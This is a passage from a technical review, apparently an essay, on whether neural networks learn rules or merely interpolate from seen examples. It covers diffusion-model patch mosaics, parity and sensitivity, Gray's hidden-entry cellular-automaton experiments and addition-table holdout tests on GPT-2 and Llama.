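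Even a complete grid stops providing close neighbours when d is large, because small differences add up over many dimensions. In a 100-dimensional grid with a spacing of 0.1, the centre of a cell is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 away from the nearest grid point. If the examples are instead a million random points in a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the nearest one to a new point is typically about 3 away, and the average one about 4. The nearest neighbour is then hardly more similar to the new input than the average example.

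According to Hsu, the expected squared error of a weighted nearest-neighbour method with n examples and suitable settings shrinks in proportion to n^(−2α/(2α + d)), where α measures the smoothness of the target function and d is the number of input dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1 + d/2α) times as many examples. For α = 1, which roughly means that the function's steepness is limited, that factor is 2.8 in one dimension, 64 in ten, and about 2 × 10^15 in a hundred.

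### What makes few examples enough

Smoothness can help. By the same formula, if α equals d/2, halving the error takes four times as many examples in any number of dimensions. Plain averaging of neighbours can't exploit that much smoothness, but methods that also estimate the function's slope and curvature can. Very smooth functions even allow some prediction outside the training region. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error rates for polynomials and neural networks on any test inputs within a larger region. How large that region can be depends on how smooth the target is, and it can keep growing if the target becomes smoother in each successive coordinate.

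A target may also depend on only a few quantities. If it depends on k of them, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs 10^k points, however large the whole input is. Bonnasse-Gahot found that four dimensions were sufficient in some networks. A grid in four dimensions would need 10,000 points, fewer than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, but one in eight dimensions would need 100 million.

The learner still has to measure similarity in the right dimensions. In Gray's cellular automata, a cell's next value depends on only three of 101 cells. Nearest neighbour on whole rows does not benefit from this, because the other 98 cells dominate the distance. If it compares only the three relevant cells, it needs just eight examples.

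Recurring parts are perhaps the most powerful of these aids. A black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels can take 2^1,024 forms, but a patch of 3 by 3 pixels can take only 2^9 = 512. If each part of the answer depends only on a small patch, a modest training set can contain a match for nearly every patch even if it contains nothing resembling the whole image. In some artificial tasks, such as the Random Hierarchy Model, small parts make up larger ones at several levels. None of these aids helps with the parity of a long string, because changing any one bit reverses the answer.

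### One rule in two codes

Whether two inputs are close depends on how one represents them. With numbers as inputs, averaging the answers to 41 + 57 and 43 + 57 gave the exact answer to 42 + 57 because, for any a and b,

((a − 1 + b) + (a + 1 + b)) / 2 = a + b,

so interpolation and the rule coincide. No test on a problem with both (a − 1, b) and (a + 1, b) in the training set could separate them. Multiplication behaves the same way, since the average of (a − 1)b and (a + 1)b is ab. If the neighbours are (a − 1, b − 1) and (a + 1, b + 1), however, the average is ab + 1. Averaging can fail completely for the last digit of a sum. The sums 3 + 5 and 5 + 5 end in 8 and 0, which average to 4, but 4 + 5 ends in 9.

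A language model receives a number as one or more tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. If each digit is a token, a natural distance between two numbers is the count of positions where their digits differ. By this measure, 1999 is as far from 2000 as a four-digit string can be, but close to 9999. The sums 43 + 57 and 92 + 57 are equally close to 42 + 57, which equals 99, but their answers are 100 and 149. The closest stored sums are therefore a poor guide to a new sum's answer.

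Whether a new addition problem lies inside the convex hull of the training examples also depends on the encoding, even when the problems, the training set and the rule stay the same. Nearly all new problems lie inside the hull when each is represented as a pair of numbers. But writing each digit as ten bits, with a single 1 marking which digit it is, makes each problem a corner of a hypercube, so every new one lies outside.

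A network can convert its input into a different representation. For example, training might lead it to compute a number's size from its digits and then interpolate on size. But computing the size requires a rule that gives each digit the right place value. Such a network would use a rule to build its representation and interpolation to produce its answer, so whether it interpolates would depend on which layer is examined.

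### New images from old patches

Image generators are the most detailed example of how comparison with seen cases can produce images that appear original. A diffusion model trains on images with random noise added, and learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) begins with a puzzle: a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could only reproduce its training set. For a finite training set, the best possible estimate of the clean image is an average of the training images, weighted by a Gaussian kernel whose width is the noise level. As the noise falls, the kernel narrows until one training image has nearly all the weight, and the process ends in a copy of that image. *Understanding diffusion models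 requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) emphasises that classifiers differ in this respect, because they can fit every training example and still do well on new ones.

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation of how real models avoid copying relies on two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The estimate for a pixel depends only on the patch around it, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it occurs. They derived the best possible estimate under these two restrictions. It is again a kernel-weighted average, but the weights for each pixel now depend only on how closely its patch matches patches from anywhere in the training images. Near the edges of an image, the comparison is with other edge patches. Pixels far apart can match different training images, so the result is a mosaic. If the process converges,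 every pixel in the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch most similar to the patch around it.

The simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the formula can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Horizontal bands at least two pixels thick satisfy this condition. If opposite edges join up, nearly five million such band patterns are possible in a 32-by-32 image. The formula can produce all of them just by making comparisons with the two training images, so a novel output is poor evidence that a model has learned a rule.

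To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli generated images from the same starting noise with their formula and with trained convolutional networks, then compared the results. They calibrated only the patch size to the networks, and it shrinks as the noise falls. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than the average. Across four sets of small images, the better-fitting version of the formula had median r² values between 0.89 and 0.96.

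The formula even reproduced mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether one region becomes a leg can't depend on how many legs the rest of the image contains. Local comparison can therefore produce a convincing leg without enforcing the rule that trousers have two.

The match was looser for a network with attention, which is not limited to local patches. The median r² was 0.77, versus 0.48 for the formula that compares whole images.

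Later work suggests that convolution may be unnecessary for this effect. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, traced the reliance on nearby pixels to the images themselves. They compared networks with the Wiener filter, which is the best estimate that uses only a weighted sum of the noisy pixels. Its weights depend on how pixel values vary together in the training data. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), this filter, like trained networks, is local on natural images and less so on aligned faces. Changing the pixel statistics of the training images with edits too small to see also changed which pixels a network relied on.

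*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) ran the competing formulas from the same 1,000 noise samples and compared the results with a trained network's images. The paper also tuned its own patch formula to imitate a second network and let the formula use images generated by that network. The table gives r² for three image sets.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | Human faces | Animal faces |
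|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of whole images | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Niedoba and colleagues' tuned patches | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Second trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The Wiener filter never looks up a patch, yet it matches or nearly matches the best patch formula on both sets of faces, so an r² of about 0.7 is weak evidence that a network compares patches. The two trained networks also agree with each other much better than any formula agrees with them, so they share something that the formulas don't capture. Niedoba and colleagues describe the remaining gap as substantial and note that their images lack overall coherence.

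Networks trained on separate images can also converge on nearly the same model, as *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) points out. Comparing whole images can explain this only if the training set grows exponentially with dimension. Comparing small patches can in principle explain it without so much data, because separate collections of photographs contain much the same patches. Other proposed explanations include limits on network size and the effects of the training procedure, and Marion and Wu consider it unclear how these interact. Kamb and Ganguli's account is strongest for small convolutional networks and simple images, and much less complete for anything larger.

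### Matching pieces of a calculation

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for arithmetic and logic puzzles. They drew each problem as a graph of intermediate results, which for long multiplication are the products of single digits, the carries and the partial sums. They suggested that transformers often succeed by matching pieces of this graph to pieces seen in training, without learning to carry out the whole procedure. As evidence, they found that the pieces leading to correct answers had appeared in training much more often than those leading to wrong answers. After further training on multiplication, GPT-3 was nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. GPT-4 got only 59 per cent of products of two three-digit numbers right.

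The frequency result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the school method also reuses memorised pieces, which Hu and colleagues call unit rules. A learner using that method would also do better on problems containing the pieces it had practised most. The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence, because the school method combines the same pieces for problems of any size.

Later work showed that the poor results were not due to a fixed limit of transformers. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model, to write out the steps of a multiplication, then gradually removed the steps during further training. The final model multiplied nine-digit numbers without writing out the steps, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. There are nearly 10^18 such problems, so it can't have stored the answers. Success at the length used in training doesn't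 show how well it would multiply longer numbers.

### When the test repeats the training set

When the test contains the same inputs as the training set, a learner can succeed without a rule or a good measure of similarity. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, found this overlap in work by Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths. McCoy and Griffiths first trained a recurrent network on thousands of small artificial languages, each a set of strings defined by a rule. They reported that it could then learn a new language from a few examples about as well as a program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi that prefers simple grammars.

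In one of the test languages, each string is n a's followed by n b's, as in "aaabbb". Short strings are much more common than long ones, because each additional pair of letters occurs with probability 2/3. In a training set of 1,000 strings, the longest had n = 16. The chance that a new string from the same source is longer is (2/3)^16, or about 0.15 per cent. A table of all the strings up to n = 16 would therefore recognise more than 99.8 per cent of a random test set without counting letters.

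The overlap was similarly large in some of the other languages. In one, nearly 96 per cent of a million test strings were "a" or "aa", and both were in the training set. Across 56 languages, the network's final test error tended to be lower where the overlap was larger, with a correlation of −0.75 for training sets of ten strings. This explains the odd result that the network seemed to do better on some complex languages than on simpler ones. Those complex languages allowed fewer different strings, so more of their test strings had also appeared in training.

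McCoy and Griffiths had scored the network on the 25 most common strings of each language. Well and colleagues added a stricter test for the language of a's and b's. For every n up to 1,000, they checked whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right place.

| Training strings | Longest n in training | Score on the 25 most common | Largest n with the correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
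| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

Yang and Piantadosi's program, which found the correct grammar from 1,000 strings, would get the ending right for any n. The network's perfect score doesn't show that difference. But the table does show more than memorisation. After 1,000 training strings, the network had seen at most 16 of the 25 most common ones, yet it still placed the ending correctly in strings more than twice as long as any in its training set. It seems to have learned an approximate way of counting that becomes less accurate as n grows, since it predicted the ending too early by an increasing margin. Training on a hundred times more data raised the limit only from 38 to 45. Networks of this type can represent an exact counter, so training probably failed to find one.

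## Which functions defeat comparison with seen cases?

Comparison with seen cases goes wrong when similar inputs have different answers. For strings of bits, a function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit changes that flip the answer, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives the average sensitivity of several functions. It is 1 for a function that reports only the first bit, grows with the square root of the length for majority (whether most bits are ones), and equals the length, the maximum possible, for parity.

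Dividing by the length gives the chance that a string one bit away has a different answer. For 101 bits, that works out as follows:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Chance that a one-bit neighbour has the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 99% |
| Majority | about 8 | 92% |
| Random function | about 50 | 50% |
| Parity | 101 | 0% |

For a random function, the values at neighbouring inputs give no information about the value at a given input. For parity, changing one bit always changes the value, so any neighbour's value is enough to work out the correct answer, but a learner that copies it is always wrong. Nim, a game in which parities decide who is winning, is a good test of game-playing networks for the same reason.

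Average sensitivity may also explain why some automata are harder for transformers than others. It rises with difficulty across the three rules mentioned earlier, from 1.75 for Rule 110 to 2 for Rule 90 and 3 for Rule 150, though three rules are not much evidence.

### The missing eighth pattern

Suppose a learner knows seven of the eight entries in the table for Rule 150 and has to predict the eighth, for the pattern 110. The correct answer is 0, because 110 has an even number of ones.

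| Bits that differ from 110 | Patterns | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010, 100, 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 000, 011, 101 | 0 |
| 3 | 001 | 1 |

All three nearest neighbours give the wrong answer, and a vote among all seven patterns goes four to three the wrong way.

The general reason is that each flipped bit reverses the parity. Write y(x) = +1 if x has even parity and −1 if it has odd parity, and let d(q, p) be the number of bits in which q and p differ. The parity-distance identity is then

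y(q) = (−1)^d(q, p) × y(p).

If a pattern at distance d has a vote of weight w(d), the seven votes add up to

y(p) × [−3w(1) + 3w(2) − w(3)].

When the weights are never negative and never increase with distance, the bracket can't be positive, so the vote goes to the wrong answer or is tied.

Gray also proves a version for longer strings. If the weight is r^d for some r between 0 and 1, as with a Gaussian kernel, the votes of all the other strings of n bits add up to y(p) × [(1 − r)^n − 1], which always has the wrong sign. But some similarity methods can get the right answer on longer strings. With four bits, a string has four neighbours at distance 1 and six at distance 2, so its nine nearest neighbours vote five to four for the right answer.

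These proofs assume that the learner has seen every string but one. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux showed in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that a Gaussian-kernel predictor needs at least 2^(d−1) examples, half of all possible strings, to get parity right on every string of d bits. For 30 bits, that is more than 500 million examples. The bound applies when the kernels all have the same width and are centered on stored examples.

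If the kernels can be placed anywhere in the space, d + 1 are enough for parity. Parity defeats comparison bit by bit, but it depends only on the number of ones, so a learner that compared strings by that number alone would need just 102 examples for strings of 101 bits, one for each possible count.

### Why gradient descent struggles too

Parity is also hard for learners that don't rely on similarity. Suppose the answer is the parity of three particular bits in a string of 50 random ones. A learner that has found two of the three still predicts the answer no better than chance, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and reverses the answer when it is 1. Barak, Edelman and colleagues explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that a guess at the set of relevant bits has zero correlation with the answer unless it is exactly right. Gradient descent depends on small improvements,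 which a partly correct guess doesn't provide.

Twenty random examples are nearly always enough to identify which three bits out of 50 determine a parity, because there are 19,600 possible choices and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. Gaussian elimination can find the right bits quickly. It treats each example as an equation whose unknowns show which bits count, and solves the equations together. With this method, about 110 random examples are almost always enough to find any parity on 101 bits.

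Networks can learn sparse parities, in which only a few bits matter. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including transformers, on strings of up to 30 bits, two to four of which mattered. With suitable settings, every kind reached 100 per cent accuracy in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of training steps grew roughly as n^O(k), where n is the string's length and k is the number of bits that matter.

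In most of these networks, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. The networks don't seem to be searching blindly until they get lucky, because a blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million runs did. Barak and colleagues propose that the gradient is very slightly different for the weights on relevant bits, and that training amplifies this difference long before it affects accuracy.

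Full parity depends on every bit, so there is no subset to find, but it is no easier to learn in practice. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves why for networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent with a little added noise. Such a network can represent the parity of k bits with k + 1 units, but from ordinary random starting weights the gradient is exponentially small in k, so the noise outweighs it and the weights move at random. Because the theorem's constants are large, it applies in typical settings only above about a thousand bits, whereas real networks fail on much shorter strings.

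The result also depends on how training starts. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) builds on a proof that gradient descent can do slightly better than chance on parities of almost all the bits if each starting weight is randomly set to +1 or −1. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) constructs a starting point from which training learns parity outright, but proves that a small amount of noise in gradient descent makes this impossible in any reasonable time.

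Hahn and Rofin trace transformers' difficulty with parity to the weights. A transformer can represent parity, but when it does so on long inputs, a tiny random change to its weights alters many of its answers. Training therefore has to find a very small region of possible weights, and this region shrinks as the inputs get longer.

Recent tests support this. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on strings of 8 to 256 bits, with up to 65,536 examples. The transformers learned majority and sparse parity, but on full parity they failed to fit even their training data. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the training process, not what a transformer can represent. They also gave the task to five pretrained language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and none solved it at 128 bits.

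Wrong answers in the data make the problem harder still, because Gaussian elimination combines equations and their errors. According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026), a 2003 algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman needs 2^O(n/log n) examples, which is only slightly better than exponential. If k bits matter and a fraction η of the answers are wrong, the algorithm in *Learning Sparse Parity with Noise in Linear Samples* (Chen, Shu and Zhou, 2024) takes time of about (ηn/k)^k when errors are rare, which still grows exponentially with k. Researchers widely conjecture that the general problem stays hard even when only about one answer in √n is wrong, according to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026). Cryptographers build on this conjecture, which *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta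 and colleagues, September 2026) calls a foundational assumption of their field.

### What makes parity learnable

Most of these results assume that zeros and ones are equally common. If each bit is instead 1 only a tenth of the time, and three bits matter, always answering "even" is right 76 per cent of the time, but copying any one of the relevant bits is right 82 per cent of the time. Because using one relevant bit already improves accuracy, gradient descent can make progress before the model uses all three.

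*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network can learn sparse parities under certain input distributions, while linear methods cannot. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea through the order of training. Its curriculum starts with strings that contain few ones and gradually adds strings with more, so that the network finds the relevant bits a few at a time.

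Intermediate steps can help even when zeros and ones are equally common. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example in which four of eight bits matter. The training data include the parity of the first two relevant bits, then that of the other two, then the parity of those two results. Each step involves only two values, which makes the search far smaller. If 16 of 32 bits matter, there are about 600 million possible subsets but only 496 pairs.

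*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from worked steps and then give the answer without writing them out. For full parity, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee with intermediate steps than without them. However, someone has to write the steps, and steps like those in the example already reveal which bits matter.

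Some networks have the steps built in. A recurrent network reads one bit at a time and can keep a running parity, which takes a single bit of memory. Hahn and Rofin note that such networks learn parity easily and generalize to longer strings.

### A transformer that fills the gap

Gray used the parity of three bits to test whether a transformer can do more than compare inputs with seen cases. Researchers had already found circuits for modular addition inside trained networks, but those circuits use smooth waves, so a critic could still call them interpolation. The proof rules out that explanation for three-bit parity.

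He trained two-layer transformers to predict several consecutive steps of Rule 150 and hid one of its eight table entries. Wherever the hidden pattern occurred, at any step, he removed that cell from the training loss, so the network never received the correct output for that pattern. The other seven entries fit two possible tables. If the hidden pattern is 110, for example, the automaton could be Rule 150 or Rule 214.

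The hidden entry still affects the loss through later steps. Suppose the network wrongly predicts 1 for a cell whose neighbourhood is 110. At the next step, that cell belongs to three neighbourhoods, its own and those of the cells on either side. Parity is sensitive to every bit, which makes comparison with seen cases fail but also means that the mistake usually makes the predictions for all three cells wrong. Most of these cells count towards the loss, which helps to expose the mistake.

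Gray used an equation solver to confirm that the data contain the answer. A single step gives no information about the hidden cells. Two steps give about 31 equations for the 12.5 unknown cells in an average row, which is enough to determine them all.

Whether a network finds the answer depends on how training links the steps. In what Gray calls soft unrolling, the network feeds its predicted probabilities back in as the next input, so the gradient can pass through all four steps. In hard unrolling, it first rounds each prediction to 0 or 1, and training relies on an approximate gradient. Without unrolling, it predicts only one step. A run counts as a success in the table if the network got at least 70 per cent of the hidden cells right. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

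| Rule | Entries hidden | Unrolling | Epochs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 150, each pattern in turn | 1 of 8 | soft | 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, the six patterns that had always failed | 1 of 8 | soft | 220 | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | soft | 50 | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | hard | 50 | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | none | 50 | 0 of 10 |

Rule D looks at five cells instead of three. The high success rate on it needs careful interpretation, because the rule mixes XOR with other operations and the proof that similarity fails doesn't cover it. A constant guess gets 62.5 per cent of its hidden cells right. Networks trained without unrolling averaged 63.1 per cent and those trained with soft unrolling averaged 96.7 per cent, so the later steps supplied the missing information. All ten runs succeeded with 14 of the 32 entries hidden, but none did with 16.

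Hard unrolling can sometimes work as well. Rule 30, another three-cell rule, has six patterns for which a vote of the three nearest neighbours is wrong. Gray found that hard unrolling recovered the hidden entry in 10 of 60 runs on these patterns.

The similarity baselines failed on Rule 150, as the proof requires. Nearest neighbour, two kernel methods and random forests (votes among many decision trees) all scored 0 per cent on the hidden entry, whether they compared the three relevant cells or the codes that the transformer had learned for those cells. Gray then gave a large random forest the same starting rows as the transformer, along with the visible cells from all four steps. It got every visible pattern right but at most 0.4 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearest neighbour on whole rows scored about 36 to 43 per cent, not far from guessing.

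The networks are unlikely to have picked the right one of the two remaining tables by luck, because they began with the wrong answer and later corrected it. On Rule 150, accuracy on the hidden cells stayed near zero until the network got about 85 per cent of the visible cells right, then rose sharply. A preference for simple functions would not have helped the networks. Abbe and colleagues found that networks tend towards the lowest-degree function that fits their data, where degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. That function also gives the wrong answer for the hidden entry of Rule 150.

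The experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate, if similarity is measured on the data as given. One network that reliably gets the hidden entry right is enough to refute it, even though other runs failed. Those failures show that success is far from guaranteed.

It is less clear that the networks learned a rule they had "never seen", as Gray's title puts it. Training gave them seven of the eight entries and the consequences of the eighth. A plain table of eight adjustable numbers has no notion of parity, but it should also be able to find the missing entry if trained through the same four steps. The recovery therefore shows that gradient descent can recover a hidden value from its effects when training exposes them, not that a network can extend a pattern from seven cases to an eighth. Gray had to expose those effects by feeding predictions back through several steps,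 which ordinary language-model training doesn't do. He says the result doesn't show that any particular large model does the same.

### Chains of operators

Gray's second test uses ordinary training, in which a transformer learns to write out an answer one symbol at a time. The network receives five whole numbers from 0 to 63, called a, b, c, d and u. The first four satisfy

(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d,

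where op₁ and op₂ are two unknown operators from a list of seven, such as XOR, OR and a shift of the binary digits. The network has to work out which two operators fit, calculate a op₁ b, and apply the second operator to that result and u. There are 49 ordered pairs of operators. Gray left one pair out of training, tested the network on it, and repeated this for each of the 49.

On problems with the missing pair, the networks averaged 41.8 per cent correct, ranging from 9.2 to 73.2 per cent across pairs. The best similarity method averaged 4.3 per cent. Nearest neighbour had to score 0 per cent on every pair, because it copies a whole stored answer and no stored answer contains the missing pair.

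When Gray trained networks to name only the operators, without writing out the calculation, accuracy on XOR followed by OR fell from 73 to 29 per cent. Replacing the operator symbols with arbitrary letters had little effect on most of the pairs he examined closely. When he swapped some of the input numbers for ones that fitted a different operator, the network usually changed only the matching operator.

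This test is closer to how language models learn, but it is easier than predicting a missing table entry, because the network had seen every operator in both positions, just never in that combination. There is also no proof that every similarity method must fail on it. A more systematic method, which estimated a table for each operator from the training chains and then tried every pair, scored at least 99 per cent on the seven missing pairs for which Gray lists results. The transformers scored between 12 and 73 per cent on those pairs, although they got 88 to 94 per cent right on the combinations they had trained on.

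## What do networks do when a whole region or length is left out of training?

In most of these experiments, networks got the missing region wrong except near its edges, although many scored perfectly when the missing examples were scattered at random. A test that withholds a whole region, combination or length of input is called a structured holdout. A network that fails this kind of test has learned a different function from the intended one. The learned function may be pieced together from remembered cases, or it may be a short rule that agrees with the intended function on every training input.

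### Holes in the addition table

Hu and colleagues built five tasks whose answers depend on two whole numbers, a and b. Three were ordinary addition, addition modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113), and addition in base 9. The fourth was to compute a + 2b + 3. The fifth was a word problem about finding how many rabbits and chickens lived on a farm from the numbers of legs and heads.

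Hu and colleagues mostly used GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, and trained it further on each task. When they split the pairs into training and test sets at random, it got every test pair right. They then retrained it with one square of neighbouring pairs left out. For ordinary addition, the square ran from 40 to 60 in both numbers and held 441 of the 10,000 pairs. The new training set was larger than the one in the random split, and every number in the square still appeared in other sums. GPT-2 got the pairs near the edge of the square right and those in the middle wrong, leaving what Hu and colleagues call a "hole".

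Holes appeared in all five tasks. They remained when Hu and colleagues extended the numbers to 499 and enlarged the left-out square in proportion, and when the training set was rebalanced so that no number was rarer than the rest. But the hole disappeared when the side of the square was cut from 20 to 10, as one would expect if GPT-2 relied on nearby sums. Pairs in the smaller square are at most six steps from a training pair, compared with eleven in the larger one.

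A learner could fill the square without knowing how to add, however, because averaging the sums on opposite sides of a gap of any width gives the right answer. The same is true of a + 2b + 3. Modular addition is a stricter test. There the square ran from 46 to 66, and the sums on either side of 56 + 56 are 45 + 56 = 101 and 67 + 56 = 123, which becomes 10 modulo 113. They average to 55.5, but the right answer is 112. So failing inside the square is good evidence that a network depends on nearby cases, but filling the square in ordinary addition would be poor evidence that it had learned a rule.

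Small transformers sometimes find a general method for modular addition long after they have fitted their training examples, a delay known as grokking. Hu and colleagues copied the set-up of one such experiment, using sums modulo 59, but withheld a square block of the addition table containing 8 per cent of the number pairs. All five networks they trained failed on pairs in that square, although training on a random 80 per cent of the pairs is enough for perfect accuracy. Networks may therefore fail to find a general method when the missing pairs all lie together, even if they find it when more pairs are missing but scattered.

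### Missing steps in written working

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out a sum column by column before answering, a format called a scratchpad. For squares with sides of 20 or more, this greatly improved accuracy, and the holes became triangles bounded by the lines where a column starts to carry.

The sum 47 + 48 is in one of these triangles. Its first step is 7 + 8 = 15, which gives 5 and a carry of 1, and its second is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The training set never contains the second step, because the units column has no incoming carry and every pair with a 4 in both tens places lies inside the square. The same is true of 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 and 5 + 5 + 1. Of the 441 withheld sums, 180 need one of these four facts.

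Hu and colleagues' argument for case-based reasoning is weaker where it relies on the triangles. Their criterion requires the training set to contain what the rule needs, and a child who relied only on a memorised addition table without those four entries would fail on the same 180 sums. The child might instead work out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4 = 8 and 8 + 1 = 9, which both occur in the units column, so the failure does show that GPT-2 did not break its steps down that far.

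They explain the larger triangle by pointing out that 5 + 5 never occurs in the tens column during training. But it does occur in the units column, and the school method uses the same addition table for every column. Failure on 52 + 53, whose tens column needs only 5 + 5, would therefore be good evidence that the network hasn't learned a rule. Their own example, 57 + 58, is less useful because it needs 5 + 5 + 1, which is missing from training.

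### Larger and newer models

Hu and colleagues ran the test on two larger models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion weights. They chose base-9 addition because both models could already add in base 10.

| Model | Training | Result in the withheld square |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | from random weights | 30% correct (92% with a random split) |
| Llama-2-7B | pretrained, then trained on the task | no clear hole |
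| Llama-2-7B | the same, with letters A to I as digits | a hole |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | pretrained, then trained on the task | 97.5% correct (99.98% with a random split) |

In a larger version of the first test, the model correctly gave 400 + 388 = 788 but answered 400 + 400 with 500 instead of 800, even though 400 comes right after 388 in base 9. It answered 400 + 401 with 501 and 400 + 402 with 502, so it followed a pattern for the last digits but got the first digit wrong.

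After pretraining, the model no longer clearly failed in the left-out region when sums were written in ordinary digits, but it still did when they were written in letters, although the rule is the same. Hu and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model biases that suit familiar notation, or that the model had already seen base-9 sums, rather than that pretraining gives it a general ability to learn rules. The pretrained Llama also did worse on sums longer than those it had trained on, and its accuracy fell from 92 per cent with four digits to 51 per cent with six.

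They also count the GPT-3.5 result as case-based because the errors clustered in one part of the square, which seems too strict. The square had sides of 300, so its centre was about 150 steps from the nearest training pair, and the model still got 97.5 per cent of the sums right. It can't have depended mainly on close neighbours. The cluster does show that training inside the square would have helped, since the error rate was more than a hundred times that of the random split.

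Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, repeated the test on OLMo-1B, an open language model from 2024. Its accuracy in the middle of the square was close to zero on both modular addition and a + 2b + 3. They also tested FANformer-1B, a model of similar size whose attention layers receive sines and cosines of their usual inputs, which makes repeating patterns easier to represent. Its accuracy showed no obvious drop there on either task, although it was pretrained on half as much text.

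Dong and colleagues conclude that their model has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. A narrower explanation is that both tasks are periodic. Sums modulo 113 repeat every 113 steps, and the last digit of a + 2b + 3 repeats whenever a rises by ten. Waves suit periodic tasks, so the change may have biased the network toward these rules without helping it learn others. All the models in these tests are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the size of their holes is a poor guide to current systems.

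### A preference for low degree

For functions of bits, Abbe and colleagues give the most precise account of what a network learns in place of the intended function. They code each bit as 1 or −1, so the parity of a set of bits is their product, such as x₁x₂ for two bits. Every function of bits is then a weighted sum of such products. The majority of three bits, for example, is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Its degree is the number of bits in its longest product, which is 3.

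Suppose the target is x₁x₂, but x₁ is 1 in every training example. The function x₂ then fits the training data equally well.

| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Target x₁x₂ | Alternative x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | no | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −1 |

The alternative, x₂, has degree 1, while the target has degree 2. A network biased toward the lowest-degree function will learn x₂ and get every unseen input wrong, whereas guessing would get half of them right.

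Other gaps work the same way. If training omits only the case where both bits are −1, the lowest-degree fit to x₁x₂ is x₁ + x₂ − 1. It matches the three combinations in training but gives −3 on the fourth, where the answer is 1. When several functions have the same degree, the theory ranks them by the total squared weight on their longest products, then on the next longest, and so on, and exactly one function always ranks lowest.

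This preference is easiest to explain in a random features model, a network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only how to combine that layer's outputs. With d input bits, each random unit contains any given product of k bits with a squared strength of roughly d^(−k). To build that product at full strength, the squared size of the trained weights has to grow at least in proportion to d^k. For 100 bits, d^k is 100 for a single bit and 10,000 for a product of two. Among the solutions that fit the training data, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, so it learns x₂ rather than x₁x₂.

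Abbe and colleagues prove the result for this model when the target depends on a few bits out of very many and the units use a suitable operation. They also prove it for two kinds of linear network, but only when the target is linear and one bit is frozen, which makes that bit and a constant interchangeable during training. For transformers they have only experiments. Transformers in which every position can use every other came very close to the lowest-degree function on three 15-bit targets. Ordinary multilayer networks learned a mostly low-degree mixture with some weight on longer products.

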